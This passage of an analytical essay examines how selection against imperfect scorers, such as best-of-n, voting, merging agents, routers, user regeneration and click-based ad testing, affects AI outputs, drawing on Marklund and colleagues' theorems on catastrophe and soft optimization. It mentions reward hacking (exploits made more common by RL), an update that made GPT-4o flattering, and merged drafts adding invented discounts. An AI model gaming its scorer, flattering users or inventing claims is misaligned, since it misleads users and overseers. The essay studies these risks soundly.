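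In Marklund and colleagues' formula, the requirement depends on how much information it takes to find any safe outcome. If one outcome in a million is safe, finding one takes only about 20 bits. They suggest that real requirements could be millions or billions of terabytes, because describing a single outcome exactly might take terabytes, but finding any safe outcome may take far less information.

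The most questionable assumption is that the values of different outcomes are independent. If they were, knowing that one way of running the grid is safe wouldn't help us judge a nearly identical way. But people's preferences do generalize, which is why reward models are useful. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version of their result, in which outcomes form groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, but the values of different groups are still independent. The result then depends on how often an agent can reach at least one outcome in a group.

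They argue that this needn't help, because similar outcomes may all be possible or impossible together. But outcomes can also be possible independently of one another. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each independently possible in one environment in a million. At least one is then possible in 63 percent of environments, so the factor of a million shrinks to about 1.6. Whether the theorem describes a serious obstacle therefore depends on how human preferences generalize, which the theorem doesn't settle.

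### Why a little optimization can still help

In the same paper, Marklund and colleagues prove that limited optimization can do better than either extreme. They start from a random choice among the best uninformed policies, then maximize the imperfect objective with a KL penalty for moving away from it. The solution is an exponential tilt, as in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For a small amount of optimization pressure λ, the gain in true value is approximately λ times the covariance between the objective and true value across the starting policies, so a small tilt improves on the starting point if the covariance is positive.

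They prove that even a tiny amount of information about preferences is enough for some objective and some λ to beat the contemporary value, provided the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. If the information is below the minimum in their main theorem, maximizing the same objective without limit is catastrophic. They call this pattern "Goldilocks' Law". It resembles the rise and fall of the gold score under best-of-n, but a designer can't use the theorem to choose λ or predict the size of the gain.

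It also doesn't directly predict how best-of-64 will behave. Best-of-64 can choose only among 64 outputs that the base policy wrote, whereas the catastrophic agent in the model can choose any policy. The starting policies in the model are safe because they are incompetent, which isn't true of a capable language model.

A later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), gives a more practical definition of catastrophe. It compares an agent's performance with the baseline value, which is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. At the other extreme is the orthogonal value, the value of a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. In the building game Minecraft, the baseline value might be that of a city that a player keeps improving, and the orthogonal value that of a world filled with random blocks.

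The degree of catastrophe is the fraction of the distance from the baseline to the orthogonal value that the agent covers. In a small grid example, the baseline is worth about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has undone half the benefits of human activity. A robot that breaks a vase falls below the baseline but barely moves towards catastrophe. By this definition, a falling gold score isn't necessarily harmful, since the selected answers may still be better than having no assistant.

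### Setting the limit from the scorer's reliability

One AI safety researcher has argued for "soft optimization", in which the strength of selection depends on how reliable the scorer is. Suppose the scorer overrates the base policy's outputs by an average of ε, counting underrated outputs as zero. By the same argument as for harm, it overrates a quantilizer's outputs by an average of at most ε/q. The average true value of those outputs is therefore at least

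average score − ε/q.

A smaller q raises the average score but also the possible error. The table shows the q that gives the highest guaranteed true value if scores follow a bell curve. All values except the percentages are in standard deviations of the score, and the last two columns are relative to the base policy's average score.

| Average overestimate (ε) | Best fraction to pick from (q) | Average score | Guaranteed true value |
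|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Top 31% | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | Top 10% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.005 | Top 1.4% | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The proposal is to estimate the scorer's reliability from examples the scorer wasn't trained on. With a more detailed model of the uncertainty, the best rule is often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also avoids the very highest scores because they are too unreliable. Pessimistic selection also limits reliance on high scores.

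The main argument for soft optimization is that designers could give an AI a narrow task, such as running an experiment, without first specifying everything people care about. The AI would only need to recognize when its knowledge of people's preferences was unreliable. The researcher expects this to be easier to learn than the preferences themselves, because a simple rule, such as being less certain about unfamiliar situations, might be enough.

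The estimate of ε is the weak point because, as with the other selection rules, the test sample could miss rare drafts that the scorer badly overrates. The designer would then choose a q that is much too small. The researcher also acknowledges that people can only label outcomes they are able to judge, and that a quantilizer might still build a maximizer. Strong optimization would require very high confidence in the scorer, so a safe limit could make the AI much less capable, and its developers would be tempted to bypass the limit.

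## How much selection AI products apply when they answer

The five-premise argument depends on deployments adding selection by a scorer. In late 2026, ordinary chat answers seem to involve almost no such selection. Some premium modes run several agents at once, but a model usually merges their work, and companies rarely explain how that model chooses between conflicting drafts. Advertising and research systems use much more selection.

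### Ordinary chat

OpenAI's reasoning models run in a standard mode by default. OpenAI says that in this mode the model writes hidden reasoning, considers several approaches and then responds. Developers can change how much it thinks, but OpenAI's description includes no step that samples several complete answers and ranks them.

The way ChatGPT displays its answers also suggests a single sample. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced in October that GPT-6 can begin answering while it is still thinking or using tools, and add more findings later. Software that compares complete answers has to wait for them to finish, so it can't have picked the opening lines of an answer that appears early. It could still select among short blocks of text, but OpenAI doesn't describe this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says early answers are not available at the Pro setting. That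 would fit a mode that waits for parallel work to finish, although OpenAI gives no reason.

Ordinary chat does include scorers that reject outputs. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of a model family released in July, describes classifiers and a separate model that reviews conversations for potential harm. If a filter replaces a blocked answer with a refusal, no other answer becomes more likely, so the filter removes some extreme outputs without selecting for others.

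### Premium modes with parallel agents

OpenAI began selling o1 pro, a more intensive mode, for $200 a month in December 2024. *Higher Reasoning*, an article about the launch, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the algorithm behind it. The *GPT‑5.5 system card* (2026) gives a little more detail about a later product, GPT-5.5 Pro. It describes Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with "parallel test time compute", meaning it pursues several lines of work at once while answering.

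According to OpenAI's current developer guide, pro mode does more work than standard mode and "aggregates" it. The word appears in a sentence about billing, so it may mean only that OpenAI adds up the tokens. The description doesn't give the number of attempts or the rule for choosing among them, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much selection pro mode applies.

ChatGPT's Pro setting gained visible agents on October 16, 2026. OpenAI says they work on different parts of a task in parallel, and users can open each completed part. If the email shop asks for a sales campaign, one agent might study competitors while another checks prices and a third writes the email. This involves no selection, because only one email is written.

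OpenAI introduced a setting called ultra with GPT-5.6 that runs four agents by default. The subagents pass their results to a primary agent, which writes the final answer, according to OpenAI's guide for companies building on the model. OpenAI says that users have to ask for subagents at other settings, whereas in ultra the model can delegate work without being asked.

OpenAI's *Multi-agent* documents a similar feature for developers. A root agent creates subagents, sends them messages, gives them further tasks and can interrupt them. By default, up to three subagents work at the same time, but there is no fixed limit on how many a run can create. In one example, three subagents review a proposed software change, one each for correctness, security and missing tests. The root agent then removes duplicate findings and resolves conflicts.

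OpenAI also recommends the feature for comparing proposals and trying separate approaches to a problem. These uses involve some selection, because the root agent may keep one approach and drop the others, with its own judgment as the scorer.

The measured gains from four agents are modest. Ultra raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 88.8 to 91.9 percent on a test of command-line work, from 90.4 to 92.2 percent on finding obscure facts online, and from 71.2 to 74.3 percent on demonstrating security flaws in complex software. OpenAI notes that ultra also uses more tokens, so these results don't show how much of the gain comes from selection and how much from doing more work.

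Other companies have described similar modes. In 2025, Google said Gemini Deep Think generates many ideas in parallel, then revises and combines them before answering. The same year, xAI described Grok 4 Heavy as a group of agents that work on a problem separately and compare notes. Both descriptions sound more like merging attempts than ranking them by a score.

Anthropic gave a clearer example of best-of-n in February 2025. To get its highest score on a science exam, it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet computing power equivalent to 256 independent samples and used a learned scoring model to choose among them. Anthropic said the released product did not include this kind of parallel sampling.

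### Why votes and merged answers behave differently

A vote can apply only a limited amount of selection pressure, however many samples it uses. Suppose the shop's assistant, when asked about delivery times, says three days in 60 percent of samples, five days in 39 percent and same-day delivery in 1 percent. With many samples, a vote almost always returns three days. That answer becomes at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as likely as in a single sample, and the KL divergence never exceeds log(1/0.6), about 0.5 nats.

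Same-day delivery, the answer a sales scorer might rate highest, almost never wins the vote. A vote maximizes how often the policy gives the chosen answer, which favors typical answers but also reinforces common mistakes. If the correct answer is five days, a single sample is right 39 percent of the time, while a vote among 64 samples is right only about 4 percent.

Voting also works only when answers can match exactly. No two of 64 sales emails are likely to be the same, which may be one reason products use a model to merge drafts instead.

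A merging model writes a new text from the drafts, usually without scoring each one. The effect depends on what the model keeps. Suppose each of four drafts independently has a 1 percent chance of containing an invented discount. A merging model that keeps every attractive offer would include an invented discount 3.9 percent of the time, the same rate as best-of-4 with a scorer that ranks drafts with discounts highest. If the merging model kept only offers that appear in at least two drafts, the rate would fall to about 0.06 percent.

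Merging also removes best-of-n's limit on how much more likely an output can become. A merged email may differ from all four drafts, and the merging model can add a false claim that none of them contained.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it relied on safety tests of the ordinary model and did not repeat them for the parallel setting. In April 2026, it treated GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, but tested the Pro setting separately where it judged that the setting "could materially impact the relevant risks". If Pro picked one of four independent answers, a fault that tests had found in one answer in 10,000 could affect at most four in 10,000 of Pro's answers. No such limit applies to a mode that merges drafts, so developers need to test that mode itself.

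### Coding tools

Some coding tools offer almost pure best-of-n, with the user as the scorer. In 2025, OpenAI's Codex let users request up to four attempts at the same task, and the code editor Cursor let them run up to eight agents on one prompt. The user could then compare the results and keep one. Users who pick the version that looks most finished are selecting for appearance, though a programmer who reads the code carefully may notice faults that tests miss.

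More often, a coding agent makes one attempt and keeps revising it until the tests pass. The formula for accepting the first independent sample that passes doesn't apply, because each revision depends on what failed before.

A whole coding session is therefore better seen as one sample from a policy that includes the loop. Test results already reflect the loop if the developer tested the agent with the same tools and budget. But if the developer tested only single replies, the results leave out the loop's effects, which may include programs the model would almost never write in a single reply.

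### Routers that combine models

A router is software that decides which model should answer a request. vLLM is an open-source project for running language models, and its *Micro-Agent* (2026) describes a vLLM router that can also call several models and return one reply. The user sees a single model called "auto". Sakana Fugu, a commercial product, similarly presents several models as one.

The vLLM router's cheapest method resembles a satisficer. It sends the request to an inexpensive model first and returns the answer if confidence in it is above a threshold. Otherwise it tries the next model. The router can measure confidence by the probability the model gave to its own words, or by having a model check whether the answer is correct.

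A router that calls each of k models at most once and returns one of their answers unchanged applies limited selection pressure, because the chance that it returns any particular answer is at most the sum of the chances that each model produces it. If a cheap model invents a discount in one email in 100 and an expensive one does so in one in 1,000, the router sends an invented discount at most 1.1 percent of the time, however badly its confidence measure works.

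The router's other methods mostly combine answers. One runs several models at once and weights their responses using quality ratings. Another collects several reasoning attempts and has a model merge them, but returns the best valid attempt if the merging fails. A third gives independent answers to a judge and then to a model that writes the final reply. A fourth assigns different roles to different models. vLLM lets the operator limit how many models run at once, so a badly configured route can't add candidates indefinitely.

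### Nominal selection pressure

The table applies the best-of-n formula to the number of samples or agents in each case, as though a scorer had ranked independent attempts at the whole task. The table omits ChatGPT's pro mode because OpenAI has not disclosed how many it uses.

| Use | Who or what selects | Samples or agents | Nominal KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat answer | Nothing, apart from safety filters | 1 | 0 |
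| Choice between two answers | The user | 2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 ultra, default | A model that merges results | 4 | 0.6 |
| Codex, several attempts (2025) | The user | 4 | 0.6 |
| Cursor, parallel agents (2025) | The user | 8 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 ultra, largest test | A model that merges results | 16 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic's science exam (2025) | A learned scorer | 256 | 4.5 |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run | Agents, staff and a proof checker | 10,000 | 8.2 |

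These figures can be far too high for agents that divide up a task. If four agents each write a different chapter of a manual, there is only one version of each chapter to choose from. The figures can be far too low for agents that share results, since a team can reach solutions that the same number of independent attempts would almost never find. Repeated rounds of selection also add up, so a system that picks the best of four versions ten times in a row can apply far more pressure than the 0.6 nats in the table.

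The largest figure in the table is below the 10 nats that reinforcement learning typically reached in OpenAI's early summarization work, and far below the 30 nats in LawrenceC's comparison. But KL divergence is a poor way to compare selection with training.

On the benchmark that Zhao and colleagues cite, reinforcement learning made exploits about 23 times as common. Best-of-4 selection could make them at most four times as common, and best-of-16 at most 16 times. For a typical premium product, training is therefore likely to matter more than selecting among a few answers.

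### Selection by users

Users also apply selection when they keep regenerating an answer until it seems good enough, which sets a threshold. If a user accepts one answer in three, the selection pressure is log 3, or 1.1 nats, more than from choosing the best of four answers. A student who wants an essay that supports a false claim, or a seller who wants a more aggressive email, can therefore apply more selection by regenerating answers than some premium modes apply.

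ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better. Each choice has little effect on the conversation, but a developer can train on millions of them. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed by weakening the signal that limited flattery.

Having many users also makes rare outputs more visible. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If each received just one answer a week, answers with a one-in-a-million probability would appear about 1,200 times a week. Most would stay private, but people tend to share the funniest, most useful or most alarming ones. The answers that circulate in public are therefore heavily selected, even when each user received a single sample.

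### Selection by clicks

Advertising systems use customers' behavior as the scorer. Google lets an advertiser supply up to 15 headlines and four descriptions for a search ad, and the advertiser can have a language model write them. Google's software then shows different combinations and favors those that perform well. There are 32,760 ways to fill an ad with three of the headlines and two of the descriptions, counting different orders separately. Perfectly selecting the best of that many independent ads would give a nominal KL divergence of 9.4 nats, close to the figure for early reinforcement learning.

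The actual selection pressure is lower because the combinations share parts and clicks are noisy. Suppose the email shop tests 64 subject lines on 10,000 customers each. On average, 2 percent of customers click, and the subject lines' true click rates have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Chance adds an error of about 0.14 points to each measured rate. The winner would have a measured click rate of about 2.6 percent and a true rate of about 2.4 percent, so the test overstates its click rate (the optimizer's curse), but it is still better than the average subject line.

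Clicks measure sales interest much more directly than a reward model's prediction does, so the regressional part of the problem shrinks as the number of customers grows. More customers don't help if misleading subject lines really get more clicks.

Advertisers can build the same feedback into a model. Meta reported in 2025 that it had trained a language model with rewards based on ads' past performance. In a ten-week test with nearly 35,000 advertisers, the model's suggestions raised click-through rates by 6.7 percent compared with suggestions from a model trained only to imitate good ads. Selection by clicks can therefore affect what an advertiser receives even when the model writes only one draft.

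### Selection in research and testing

Research systems often keep populations of candidates. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, has language models propose changes to computer programs, scores the new versions automatically and builds on those that do well. Google adopted a rule AlphaEvolve discovered for assigning work to computers in its data centers. The selection took place before deployment, so someone watching the rule run would see no sampling, even though heavy search had produced it.

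Developers also deliberately search for bad outputs. Before the general release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 700,000 hours on an A100, an older AI chip, for automated attempts to break the models' safeguards. Such a search can find failures that ordinary sampling would almost never reveal. It is most informative about a deployment that selects heavily among outputs if it looks for the outputs that the deployment's scorer would favor.

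### What heavy selection costs

Few chat users probably apply much selection, judging by prices and access rules. ChatGPT's Pro plans cost $100, $200 or $500 a month, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. Free, Go and Plus users can't choose the Pro setting in ordinary chat, and Pro subscribers can use it only up to a limit. OpenAI says that someone on the $200 plan who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro is automatically switched to GPT-5.6 at medium effort. Ultra is somewhat more widely available, since OpenAI also included it in Codex for Plus subscribers. The plan descriptions don't include how many people subscribe or how often they use the heavier modes.

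However, generating many short drafts through the developer interface is cheap. The table gives the cost of writing 600-token emails at OpenAI's launch prices for GPT-5.6, excluding the cost of the instructions, the hidden reasoning and the scorer.

| Drafts | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.004 | $0.02 |
| 64 | $0.23 | $1.15 |
| 10,000 | $36 | $180 |

Reasoning can add a lot to these amounts. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output and estimates that a response may need from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. With 5,000 reasoning tokens per draft, 64 drafts from Sol would cost about $11.

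Even 64 drafts may not be worth the money for a reply to one customer about a $20 order. If the shop sends the same email to 100,000 people, choosing among 10,000 drafts from Sol without extra reasoning costs less than a fifth of a cent per recipient. Selection therefore makes the most economic sense when one output reaches many people or a single success is very valuable.

One of two reasonable ways to read these figures is to count answers, and by that count selection hardly matters. If 1 percent of all answers came from best-of-4 and the rest were single samples from the same policy, selection could make a fault at most 3 percent more common across all answers.

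Selection could matter much more if outputs are weighted by their consequences. An advertisement shown to millions, a program that runs in every data center and a solution to a famous problem are each one output, but someone may have chosen each from thousands of candidates. AI companies also have the computing power and the incentive to search heavily in their own research. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, while its staff's use of agents, measured in tokens, had grown about 22-fold. Those figures measure how much agents are used but not how many candidates are discarded, so people outside the company don't know how much selection this work involves.
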